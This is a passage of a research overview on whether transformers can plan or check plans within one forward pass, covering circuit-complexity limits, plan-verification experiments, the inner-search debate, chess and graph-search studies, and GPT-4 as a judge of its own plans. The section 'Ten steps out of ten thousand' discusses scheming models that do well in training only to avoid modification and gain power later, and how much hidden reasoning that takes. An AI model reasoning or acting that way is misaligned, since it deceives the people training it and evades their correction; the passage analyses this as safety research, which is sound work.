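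The P-complete problems, which are as hard as anything in P, resist this kind of parallel treatment. Unless every problem in P is also in a class called NC, no transformer can solve them with a number of layers that grows only as a power of log n. Merrill and Sabharwal mention one P-complete problem that amounts to a very easy kind of planning. The problem is to decide whether a conclusion follows from some facts and a set of rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does that one". If we read each rule as an action, this is planning with actions that only add facts and never require a fact to be absent. (Bylander's NP-complete version allows such requirements.) An ordinary computer can solve it quickly by applying rules until nothing new appears, but it may have to apply them one after another, because a rule can depend on a fact that an earlier rule added.

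Brown-Cohen and colleagues give planning in Markov decision processes, where actions have random results, as another example of a problem that ordinary algorithms can solve in polynomial time but low-depth circuits probably cannot. They conclude that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass.

### Checking a plan in parallel

For the planning problems described so far, all the steps of a plan can be checked at once, even though each action changes the state in which the next one takes place.

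The reason is that each action always adds and deletes the same facts. To find out whether a fact is true just before step i, one can ignore the rest of the state and look for the last earlier action that changed this fact. If that action added it, it is true, and if the action deleted it, it is false. If no earlier action touched it, it is as it was at the start. In the six-step plan for the three blocks, the fifth step is to pick up A, which has three preconditions:

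| Precondition | Last earlier action that changed it | True? |
|---|---|---|
| A is clear | Step 1, lift C off A | Yes |
| The hand is empty | Step 4, stack B on C | Yes |
| A is on the table | None, so it is as at the start | Yes |

None of these answers depends on the others, so a circuit can look up every precondition of every step at the same time, treating the goal as the precondition of an imaginary last step. It then checks that all the answers are "yes". The circuit's depth doesn't depend on the length of the plan, so the whole check lies within TC⁰.

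*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) describes a transformer that works this way. It has a single layer with one attention head per fact. An attention head is the part of a layer that fetches information from earlier tokens. When an action needs a fact, the head for that fact finds the most recent action that changed it. The paper proves that, with the right weights, this network correctly judges whether every action in a sequence of any length is compatible with the ones before it. The paper's version leaves out the initial state and the goal, but the same method covers both.

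The argument fails if an action's effects depend on the state. Planning researchers call these conditional effects. For example, a switch might turn a light on if it is off and off if it is on. If we know only that somebody pressed the switch at step 9, we can't tell whether the light is on at step 10.

How much harder this makes the check depends on the problem. For the switch alone, the check depends only on whether the number of presses is odd or even. Circuits in TC⁰ can count, so a single pass is still enough in principle. Now suppose a ball lies under one of five cups, and each action moves it according to its own rule, such as "from cup 1 to cup 3, from cup 3 to cup 4, from cup 4 to cup 1". The order of the actions matters, and counting no longer works. Tracking the ball is as hard as the task with five objects, so it probably lies outside TC⁰, though a number of layers proportional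 to the logarithm of the plan's length would be enough.

If the number of facts can grow with the plan, checking becomes P-complete. Any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can be turned into a plan with one action per gate. The action for an AND gate with inputs x and y adds the fact g, which represents the gate's output, if x and y are both true. The actions for OR and NOT gates work similarly. Performing the actions in order computes the circuit's output, and the plan reaches the goal exactly when that output is true. Evaluating a circuit is a standard P-complete problem, so no method can check all such plans in a few parallel rounds unless NC equals P.

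*On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2011) contains matching results. One of its proofs uses the fact that a plan with unconditional effects makes the same additions and deletions from any initial state. For plans with conditional effects, it describes a circuit of depth 7c + 2 that checks c steps, so the depth grows linearly with the plan's length.

One forward pass can therefore check an ordinary plan of any length, so the premise that judging is a short computation holds especially strongly for these plans. It doesn't hold for plans with conditional effects, although a conventional program can check those quickly too.

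### Whether trained transformers learn the check

Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of this field, calls it a central challenge to relate the formal results to trained models.

In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, with the architecture of the early language model GPT-2, to check plans of 11 to 100 actions. Each network received an initial state, a plan and a goal, and had to output "correct" or "incorrect" with no chain of thought. They then tested whether the networks could also judge plans of 101 to 200 actions.

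The results depended on how the rules describe actions. Sarrof and colleagues call a problem well-formed if no action adds a fact that is already true or deletes one that is already false. In such a problem, additions and deletions of a fact alternate, so the network only has to count them. The rules for the three blocks are well-formed. Every action either fills the hand or empties it, so the hand is empty whenever the two kinds of action have happened equally often. Networks generalised well to longer plans in well-formed problems.

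The networks did worse when actions could be redundant, for example when a plan could add red balls to a bag that already contained some. Counting then fails, and the network has to find the last action that changed the fact in question. Accuracy fell as plans grew longer, although a transformer with suitable weights and a suitable form of attention can find that action in a plan of any length. Núñez-Molina and colleagues likewise found that networks with standard attention did not generalise to long sequences, but that the same networks generalised when they used a form of attention that favours the most recent match.

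The networks did worst, no better than chance, on a version of the game Lights Out with conditional effects, in which pressing a light on a 5 × 5 grid switches that light and its neighbours. The difficulty lies in learning the task rather than in a lack of serial depth, because a light's final state depends only on its initial state and on whether an odd or even number of presses affect it, and TC⁰ includes such problems. The paper's theory predicts this difficulty, since it places such odd-or-even tasks outside the class that transformers can learn to extend to longer inputs.

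The researchers also made the game well-formed by replacing each press with a set of separate actions, one for every combination of on/off states of the affected lights. Pressing a corner light affects that light and its two neighbours, so it became 2³ = 8 actions. Networks generalised perfectly on this version. But whoever writes a plan in this form has to know the state of the affected lights before each press. The plan then records that state, so the judge has less of it to track, much as a model has less to track when it writes a chain of thought.

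About 70% of the problem types in one part of a 2023 planning competition have generators that produce only well-formed problems, so the favourable case is common, at least among benchmarks. The results concern small networks that learned a single task from scratch, and they are weak evidence of what a large language model trained on much of the internet can check.

### Comparing candidates at a single token

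Picking the best of several scores adds a difficulty of its own if the model has to do the scoring inside one forward pass. Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, makes an argument about this and credits it to Fabien Roger, another researcher in the field.

At any one token position, a forward pass uses each layer's weights once. A model that scores several candidates at the same position, such as the last token before its answer, therefore needs a separate copy of the scoring circuit in its weights for each candidate. If the candidates appear at different places in the text, a single circuit can score each one at its own position, because the same weights operate at every position. A later token then only has to compare the results.

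With four actions available at each step, there are 64 possible sequences of three actions, and scoring them all at one position would take 64 copies of the scoring circuit unless the network used a shortcut. This is a reason to expect that training will rarely produce such a design, though it doesn't prove that networks can't work this way. The reason is weaker if the scoring circuit is small and easy to copy. The argument also assumes that the network runs through its layers only once. Looped transformers, a newer design, run the same block of layers several times before producing a token, so they can reuse a circuit at the same position.

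Mallen tested the idea on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, two OpenAI models from 2023. The models had to name the candidate with the highest value. Each candidate was an index and a list, such as (2, [3, 2, 1]), and its value was the list item at that index. Counting from zero, the value of this candidate is 1.

| Setting | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Explain first, then answer | Best of its three results | Best of its three results |
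| Answer with one letter, instructions before the candidates | Failed | Succeeded to some extent |
| Answer with one letter, instructions after the candidates | Failed | Failed |

In the second setting, the model has the information about what to compute as it reads each candidate, so it can use one circuit at many positions. In the third, that information comes only after all the candidates, so the model has to score and compare them in the last few tokens. GPT-4-turbo's results fit the argument about copies.

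GPT-4-turbo's failure in the third setting may instead come from difficulty scoring each pair, and have little to do with the number of candidates. Mallen also gave the models just one pair and asked for its value. When the instructions came after the pair, GPT-4-turbo did poorly even on this, and worse than GPT-3.5-turbo. Mallen ran the experiment in a day with lightly tuned prompts. Another researcher had been asking GPT-3.5-turbo to apply a rearrangement several times in a single pass. This researcher then moved all the instructions to the front and also saw better results.

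Both models are several generations old, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. But it shows that the order of the text can affect how well a model judges without a chain of thought, so a failure with one prompt doesn't prove that a task is too deep for one forward pass.

### Ten steps out of ten thousand

Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming contains an estimate that depends directly on how many steps fit into one forward pass. Carlsmith considers models that do well in training only to avoid modification and gain power later. Unlike a model that simply wants to do well in training, such a model has to work out that doing well serves its long-term goal. He asks whether this extra reasoning would take enough computation for training to select against it.

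Carlsmith imagined a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. Suppose the extra reasoning takes at least ten steps, and the model can't start on its actual task until they are complete. It then uses up about

10 / 10,000 = 0.1%

of the computation that could have gone into the task. On the other side, Carlsmith estimated that a schemer might save at most a millionth of its parameters, or 0.0001%, by having a goal that is simpler to represent. The cost therefore seemed larger than the benefit, though Carlsmith called the calculation "very initial and hazy" and thought that both effects could disappear in the noise of training.

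The result depends heavily on what counts as a step. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a formula for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of values a layer holds for each token, and S is the number of tokens. For a model with 100 layers, 8,192 values per token and 65,536 tokens, this gives 8,500 operations, close to Carlsmith's 10,000. But these are single additions and multiplications, and ten of them are not enough for the reasoning that Carlsmith had in mind. If each step of reasoning takes one layer, ten steps use up 10% of a model with 100 layers. If each takes five layers, which is roughly what it took in the experiment with rearrangements to double the length, they use up half.

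However, the extra reasoning can take a smaller share of the computation than of the layers, because one part of a layer can work on it while the rest works on the task. Carlsmith mentioned this possibility, and added that the estimate might not apply to models with memory or with more recurrent processing, in which results return to earlier layers.

The depth of a single pass has changed little so far. Sheffield and colleagues found that it has grown slowly in open models, and that no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 operations. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives 21,235 for one version of Gemma 4, but the two papers count operations differently, and both give upper bounds. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be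 two or three times as deep as the models just before it, since those may have been shallower than GPT-4.

Changing the model's design could raise the figure much faster. In Meta's COCONUT, the model feeds its internal numbers back into the first layer without turning them into words, so its depth is that of one pass multiplied by the number of rounds. DiffusionGemma revises a draft of its text over several rounds. Its depth is up to 608,016 if the drafts are treated as unreadable, nearly 29 times that of the corresponding ordinary model. If the drafts count as readable text, the two models are about equally deep.

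Developers have mostly added sequential steps by letting models write more. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* answers Carlsmith's estimate on these grounds. It discusses DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and an early version, R1-Zero, whose developers put no pressure on it to keep its reasoning harmless. The author guesses that the time spent on scheming does not matter for such models, because they have steps to spare and training doesn't penalize a little wasted text. The author proposes testing this by giving a model a short passage of scheming at the start of its reasoning and seeing whether training removes it, and puts the probability that it would survive at 75%, even with a mild penalty for length. The post attributes the absence of scheming in these models mainly to their training on human text.

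A long chain of thought changes the numbers completely. Suppose a model has 100 layers and writes 65,536 tokens of reasoning. The longest path then runs through

65,536 × 100 = 6,553,600

layers, compared with 100 for a single pass. At 8,500 operations per pass, this is about 557 million operations in sequence. If the model wrote out Carlsmith's ten steps in 20 tokens each, they would take up 200 tokens, or 0.3% of the text. This is a larger share than Carlsmith's 0.1%, but 65,336 tokens would remain for the task.

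Even a chain of thought this long allows only a modest exhaustive search. With four possible actions at each step, there are 65,536 sequences of eight actions. A model that spent one token judging each sequence would use up its whole chain of thought to look eight steps ahead. To look further, it would need value estimates good enough to replace some of the search.

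## What networks learn when trained to choose good actions

A network has to learn such value estimates in training. Training might also produce a network that compares candidate actions internally, and AI safety researchers disagree about how likely this is.

### The dispute over inner search

Hubinger's remark that search is a simple procedure is part of an argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper Hubinger co-wrote. The paper argues that training tends to favour compact solutions. Storing a good response for every situation takes much more information than storing a goal and a procedure for finding actions that serve it. Training may therefore produce networks that search.

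Ivan Vendrov disputed this in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022). Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, but a short program can be slow. Vendrov's example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it happens to be in order. A network in training has a fixed amount of computation per answer, so any computation it uses to compare candidates is unavailable for improving its direct response. If it divided its computation equally among 30 moves, each would get about 3%. Vendrov therefore expected networks to learn something closer to a bundle of heuristics than to search, except in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes.

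In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), John Wentworth replied that Vendrov's picture of search was too narrow. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store looks for a free slot in their calendar, because their schedule rules out most plans, and then picks a store near wherever they will be. They don't list possible trips and discard the bad ones. Similarly, a route-finding program such as A* searches for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle by finding routes to places in between, rather than listing complete routes. It uses the straight-line distance to Seattle to decide which of these partial routes to extend.

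The straight-line distance is the answer to an easier problem without obstacles. Wentworth calls this method relaxation, and it produces useful estimates for many kinds of problem. Another example is the estimate h⁺, which ignores that actions delete facts. Wentworth uses "search" to mean any process that can take any of a broad range of problems and return a plan. A network that faces varied problems would benefit from such a process, especially since it could reuse it on each subproblem.

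Vendrov largely accepted the point about relaxation and now considered inner search resembling A* substantially more likely, but thought that reusing a procedure on subproblems would help only networks with loops, which ordinary transformers lack. Vendrov still rejected the argument from compactness, because if training favoured short descriptions so strongly, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. In practice, its performance drops sharply when it is shrunk by more than a factor of about two.

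The disagreement is partly about the word "search". Another reader asked Wentworth how one solves the subproblems without trying options, since even a program that lists open stores has to go through a database. Wentworth answered that trying options is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the effort goes into making it small. On this view, a planner still judges candidates, but far fewer. How well it plans then depends on its heuristics, which can mislead it, as h⁺ does with the three blocks.

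### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge's post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two kinds of optimiser by when they do most of their computation. A direct optimiser works out a solution to each problem as it arises, and can use as much computation as time allows. An amortised optimiser learns from many solved examples to map problems directly to solutions. This training takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little.

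A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough time, whereas an amortised player must be trained on millions of games and may do badly in positions unlike those it learned from. Many systems combine both methods. AlphaGo, for example, uses learned estimates to choose which moves to search.

Like Garfinkel, Millidge suspected that a transformer would have trouble running a powerful direct optimiser inside a forward pass. A commenter objected that nobody knows what kind of network direct optimisation requires. The commenter added that language models imitate goal-directed people well, which suggests that the models do something close to search internally. Another commenter replied that heuristics learned in training could produce the same behaviour.

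*Clarifying mesa-optimization* takes a middle position on mesa-optimisation, which is optimisation that a trained network does itself. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second per move. The grandmaster has no time to search systematically and relies on heuristics that come partly from years of slower search. The post predicts that networks trained on mazes or small optimisation problems will also use messy heuristics rather than apply the same clean step repeatedly. Experiments with small networks can test this prediction.

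### How much judging a chess network can learn

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a transformer can learn to judge chess moves. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish searched through continuations for 50 milliseconds per move. The researchers then trained transformers to predict the resulting 15.3 billion action values.

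The largest network has 270 million parameters and 16 layers. To choose a move, it runs one forward pass for each legal move, usually about 30, and takes the move with the highest predicted value. The paper calls this playing without search because the network examines no continuations. But it still lists the options, scores each one and takes the best, the same method recommended in the argument in question.

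The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

The researchers also compared three things a network might learn to predict, using smaller networks of 9 million parameters. One network predicted action values. Another predicted the value of a position and chose the move that led to the worst position for the opponent. A third imitated Stockfish by predicting its preferred move. The ratings below are relative to the imitating network.

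| Network predicts | Puzzles solved | Agreed with Stockfish's move | Rating, same games | Rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Position values | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

When all three networks learn from the same games, the one that predicts action values has an advantage because each position gives it about 30 examples instead of one. With equal numbers of examples, the two networks that predict values play equally well. The imitation network remains about 250 Elo points behind, so it would score only about 19% against either of them.

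Ruoss and colleagues suspect that imitation does worse because Stockfish's preferred move contains less information than a value. The move alone doesn't show how much better it was than the alternatives. But the imitating network also has only one forward pass per board position, while the others have one for each candidate move. If Mallen is right that a single position in the text needs a separate scoring circuit for each candidate, we would expect a similar gap for this reason too. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

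Other chess programs show the same pattern. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and the similar Leela Chess Zero have networks that can either propose a move directly or evaluate the position after each move. These are their ratings in the researchers' own tournament:

| Program | Proposes a move directly | Evaluates each move | Searches with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
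| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

In the same tournament, the 270-million-parameter transformer was rated 2299 and its teacher, Stockfish, was rated 2711. With that gap, the transformer would score about 9% against Stockfish.

The transformer learned from action values that its teacher, Stockfish, computed by search. At 50 milliseconds per move, this would have taken 8,864 days, or more than 24 years, without parallel processing. Training stored an approximation of these values in the network's weights, so the transformer takes 57 milliseconds on average to choose a move, compared with about 1.5 seconds for Stockfish.

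The approximation fails in ways one would expect of amortised choice. Chess masters who reviewed the network's games found that in most of its losses to other programs, it made a single tactical blunder that the opponent exploited. The 9-million-parameter network was rated 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares.

The networks also had trouble finishing games they were winning. Every move that preserves a forced win has a value of 100%, so a win in three moves looks the same as a win in five, and the network may switch between winning plans without completing any of them. The agent that keeps picking up block B and putting it down has the same problem. The researchers let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five were almost certain to win, so their player did use a little search.

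More layers helped only up to a point. With the total number of parameters held constant, networks of 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of the puzzles, while those with 2 and 4 layers solved 54.7% and 40.5%.

The experiment shows that a fairly small transformer can learn good action values from billions of examples if a strong judge, here Stockfish, labels them. Most of the text that language models learn from has no such labels. A written record of a chess game mainly shows which moves people played, so learning from it is closer to imitating players weaker than Stockfish. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model given games in written notation, solved 66.5% of the puzzles. It had learned a good deal about judging chess positions, but much less than the specialised network.

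### Trading search for training

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) measured how much training it takes to replace search. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He then varied the size of the search they could use during play, from 1 to 512 positions.

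On the 9 × 9 board, using ten times as much computation in training could reduce the computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen, at the same playing strength. At that rate, a hundred times the training would reduce the computation for each move by a factor of 225. Because training happens once and search is repeated at every move, extra training lowers the total computation if the system makes enough moves.

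Much of the training consisted of search. In AlphaZero's method, the network plays against itself with the help of a search, which here covered 64 positions per move, and learns from the stronger play that results. Its weights therefore contain the results of earlier searches, as they do when a network is trained on Stockfish's values.

The computation needed to replace search by training a perfect player increased sevenfold with each step up in board size. On that trend, a 9 × 9 board takes 7⁶, or nearly 118,000, times as much computation as a 3 × 3 board.

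Developers of language models face a similar choice between training a model for longer and letting it write more before it answers. Jones's result makes it plausible that each can partly replace the other, but there is no reason to expect them to trade off at the same rate outside a small game with fixed rules.

### Learning to search a graph

The chess results don't show whether the network has learned heuristics or something more systematic, but simpler problems make it possible to find out. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) gave small transformers a start, a goal and a list of one-way connections between numbered points, and trained them to name the next point on a path to the goal. This task is equivalent to proving a conclusion from simple rules of the form "if A, then B".

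The researchers measured difficulty by look-ahead, which is roughly the number of steps one must follow along the paths from the start to tell the right one from the wrong ones. Most random networks of points need a look-ahead of only one or two, so the researchers also created a balanced training set in which all look-aheads were equally common and heuristics did not help. Each transformer had six layers and trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 points.

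| Training data | Accuracy at look-ahead 4 | At look-ahead 5 | At look-ahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs | 93% | 26% | 49% |
| Balanced, all look-aheads | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Balanced, look-ahead up to 12 | 100% | 100% | 49% |

The transformer trained on random graphs failed at look-ahead 5 because too few of its training examples needed that much look-ahead. The one trained on look-aheads up to 12 still had 96% accuracy at 14, but its accuracy fell quickly after that.

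Saparov and colleagues then examined how the successful transformers worked. For each point, the transformer stores which other points are reachable from it. Each layer merges overlapping records, so the distance covered can double with each layer, as in the construction by Merrill and Sabharwal. Saparov's team found this method in at least 92% of the examples they sampled at each look-ahead, and almost never in an untrained transformer.

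This counts against the prediction in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, since the transformer repeats the same clean step. It also shows that a forward pass without loops can systematically work out where actions lead. But the training data left no useful heuristics, which is close to the exception that Vendrov allowed. The method also extends the records of all points at once, rather than comparing candidates one by one.

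Larger graphs were much harder to learn. Of 14 training runs with eight-layer transformers and graphs of up to 50 points, almost none succeeded. Larger transformers didn't help on graphs of up to 31 points, where the researchers found no relation between the number of parameters (0.9 million to 60.4 million) and the amount of training needed to find the solution. Serial depth was not the obstacle, because eight rounds of doubling are enough for paths of 256 steps.

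Writing out the search helped only partly. In one experiment the transformers learned to continue a depth-first search, which follows a path to its end and then goes back to the last branch it has not tried. Three layers were enough for every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger transformers needed fewer examples but more computation overall.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for such failures. The paper proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide whether two points are connected if no shortest path in the graph is longer than 3ᴸ steps. The model learns the exact algorithm when trained on graphs within this limit, but when trained mostly on larger ones it learns a crude heuristic based on how many connections each point has. Ordinary transformers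 also learned the exact algorithm when the researchers removed graphs above the limit from the training data.

This shows that harder examples can make a network learn less, but it doesn't fully explain the results of Saparov and colleagues, because the limit with eight layers is 6,561 steps, far more than a graph of 50 points can require.

Saparov and colleagues suggested starting with easy problems, and two papers from 2026 prove that this can work in simple cases. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, a transformer explores trees and receives a reward for success. After training on trees one level deep, it still hasn't learned to back out of a dead end further down. It learns this from trees two levels deep, and can then search deeper trees as well.

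*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search. The proof assumes that the set of training problems is designed to be symmetrical and that the first layer stays fixed. According to the paper, large trained models appear to search only approximately and with the help of heuristics, which its theory doesn't cover.

The transformers' failure to benefit from scale is weak evidence about large language models, which can have thousands of times as many parameters as the largest transformer tested. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to search might emerge at a much larger scale. The sensitivity to training data seems more likely to carry over to large language models. If most problems in a model's training text can be solved by looking a step or two ahead, the model may learn to look only that far.

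The transformers in these experiments could also read every connection in the input, whereas a language model stores much of its knowledge of the world in its weights. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) came closer to that situation by presenting the connections as separate training examples. The transformers learned which points were connected in some types of graph but not in others.

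### Why next-token training can miss an easy choice

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes an easy problem that standard training fails to teach. In the path-star task, named for the shape of its graph, several separate paths of equal length lead away from a starting point, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The input lists all the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal. The model has to write out the path from start to goal.

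Only the first step requires a choice, because every later point has just one connection leading onwards. That choice is easy to make by working backwards from the goal, because only one connection leads into the goal, one into the point before it, and so on back to the start.

The trouble comes from teacher forcing, the usual way of training a model to predict the next token. For each token of the answer, the model receives the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. From the second step on, it can therefore find the previous point in the list of connections and copy the point that follows. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

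Once the model has learned the cheat, predicting the later tokens no longer trains it to work backwards. Only the first step could still do so, but it gives almost no guidance. To get it right, the model has to combine one look-up for each step of the path, and a single wrong look-up makes the result no better than a guess. With ten possible operations for each of five look-ups, there are 100,000 combinations, and the training signal doesn't show when one is nearly right. Bachmann and Nagarajan proved that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn from the first step alone grows exponentially with the length of the path.

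The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a network with a different design, each on up to 200,000 examples. The models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they chose the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is 20% of the time with five paths. When given a random first step, the models almost always followed that path correctly to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. They could predict each later step but had not learned which first step to take.

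Two changes to training helped. Having the model write the path backwards meant that each token required only a single look-up, so even models trained from scratch could solve the task. Replacing the correct earlier tokens with blanks made the cheat impossible. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could no longer fit even the training data.

Later methods did better. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) trained a model to fill in hidden tokens in any order, and the model solved the task reliably. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained a model to also predict how soon later tokens would appear. That model was perfectly accurate with five paths of length five, where models trained to predict several tokens at once failed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a model to predict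 its own next internal state as well as the next token. After training on 200,000 examples, the model solved close to 100% of problems for every graph shape tested.

In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), standard next-token models still performed at chance, with about 20% accuracy on five paths. Diffusion models, which learn to fill in a text in many orders, reached nearly 100%. But the diffusion models' success depended on the random starting weights, and runs that didn't learn the backward order early could also end up at chance.

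The first step can be learned by itself. Saparov and colleagues trained one of their transformers only on star-shaped graphs and only to predict the next point, and it solved new graphs of this kind with 100% accuracy. It had more than 4,000 times as many examples, and its paths varied in length, so it may have learned from the short ones first. Each token could also use information from the tokens after it, which most language models don't allow. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) called it an open question whether a standard language model can learn the path-star task through teacher forcing.

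It is unclear how often large language models face the same problem. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls the task a textbook adversarial example, and real text seldom hides a decision so completely. But *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that any graph with junctions is a combination of star graphs, so the same choice occurs within larger problems. GPT-2 Large failed despite its pretraining, so general knowledge of language was not enough at that scale.

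All these models had to choose a first step before writing anything else. A model that can write a chain of thought could trace the path back from the goal and then copy it in the right order. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their result is consistent with earlier findings that models can learn difficult multi-step tasks if the training data shows the intermediate steps before the answer.

### Training on the search itself

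In *Beyond A\** (2024), Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained Searchformer, a transformer from Meta, on examples that show these steps. The examples came from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get one permanently stuck. They ran A\* on many puzzles and recorded each run as text, including when the algorithm added a state to its search or removed one. The model learned to write out such a search, followed by the plan.

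The researchers then used expert iteration, training the model further on shorter searches that still led to the best plan. The final model found an optimal plan for 93.7% of new puzzles. It used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A* program it had learned from, or 12.7% in another version of the paper.

Lehnert and colleagues compared this method on mazes with training a model to write the plan immediately. The models that wrote out a search did better, even when they were five to ten times smaller and had a tenth of the training data. This is what one would expect from the path-star task, because the model can base the first move of the plan on the search it has already written.

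The reduction in search steps suggests that the model had amortised part of the search. It had learned to skip some of the states that A* would have examined, which requires some judgement about which states are worth examining.

Searchformer shows that a transformer can learn to search in text and then improve on the procedure it copied. But Searchformer learned from an existing algorithm, A*, on puzzles with exact rules and a clear test of success. A large language model planning a research project or a business trip has no such algorithm to learn from, so it would have to learn from human reasoning or its own attempts.

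## Tests of language models as judges of actions and plans

Researchers can show large language models an action or a plan and ask for a verdict, to test how well the models have learned to judge. Several early tests used plan checking, which in theory takes little computation.

### GPT-4 as a judge of its own answers

In 2023, many researchers hoped to improve language models through self-critique, in which a model judges its own answer and revises it if it finds a fault. Their hope was based largely on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

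Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as a judge of its own plans on 100 block-stacking problems. GPT-4 wrote a plan, and a separate query asked GPT-4 whether the plan was correct. If the verdict was negative, GPT-4 tried again with the criticism in its prompt. The loop stopped when the judge approved a plan, or after 15 rounds. The researchers also ran the loop with VAL, a conventional plan-checking program, as the judge. VAL is a sound verifier, which means its verdict on a plan is always correct.

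| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no judge | 40% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 55% |
| VAL as judge | 88% |

GPT-4's main fault as a judge was approving bad plans. At the end of the loop, it approved 54 of the 55 correct plans, but also 38 of the 45 faulty ones. It judged 61 of the 100 plans correctly, six more than if it had approved every plan.

These figures make GPT-4 look worse than it was, because the loop ends as soon as it approves a plan. A faulty plan that GPT-4 approves always enters the count, while one that it rejects usually gives way to a new attempt. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, measured the error rates separately from the loop. In block stacking, GPT-4 approved 64 of 345 faulty plans and rejected 24 of 155 correct ones. (The paper gives an overall accuracy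 of 71.8%, but these counts imply 82.4%.)

Stechly and colleagues also used three other tasks. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player gives each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points match. The third task was the version of block stacking with misleading action names such as "attack" and "feast".

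| Task | Solved in one attempt | Solved with self-critique | Solved with sound verifier | Faulty answers approved | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Block stacking | 40% | 55% | 87% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Block stacking, renamed | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

In graph colouring and renamed block stacking, GPT-4 rejected nearly every answer, including its own correct ones, so its answers after self-critique were less accurate than its first guesses. It judged colourings with 72.4% accuracy, below the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting them all. It approved a larger share of the faulty colourings than of the correct ones.

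In the table, the sound verifier gave GPT-4 feedback on the first error in each attempt, but most of the benefit came from having many guesses and a reliable verifier. The researchers also asked GPT-4 the same question up to 25 times without feedback and used the verifier to pick out a correct answer. This solved 42% of the Game of 24 puzzles, 44% of the colourings and 14% of the renamed problems, all higher than the results with feedback and up to 15 attempts. Feedback did better only in ordinary block stacking, with 87% against 72%.

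A judge with moderate error rates can also do worse in a loop than those rates suggest. Suppose 40% of proposed plans are correct, and GPT-4 judges them with the error rates measured for block stacking. Then about 34% of proposals are correct and approved and 11% are faulty and approved, so three quarters of the approved plans are correct. The actual loop achieved only 55%. One likely reason is that problems differ in difficulty. On a hard problem, nearly every proposal is faulty, and the loop keeps producing new ones until the judge approves one. GPT-4 may also be worse at spotting its own mistakes than other faults.

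### Does it help that checking takes fewer steps?

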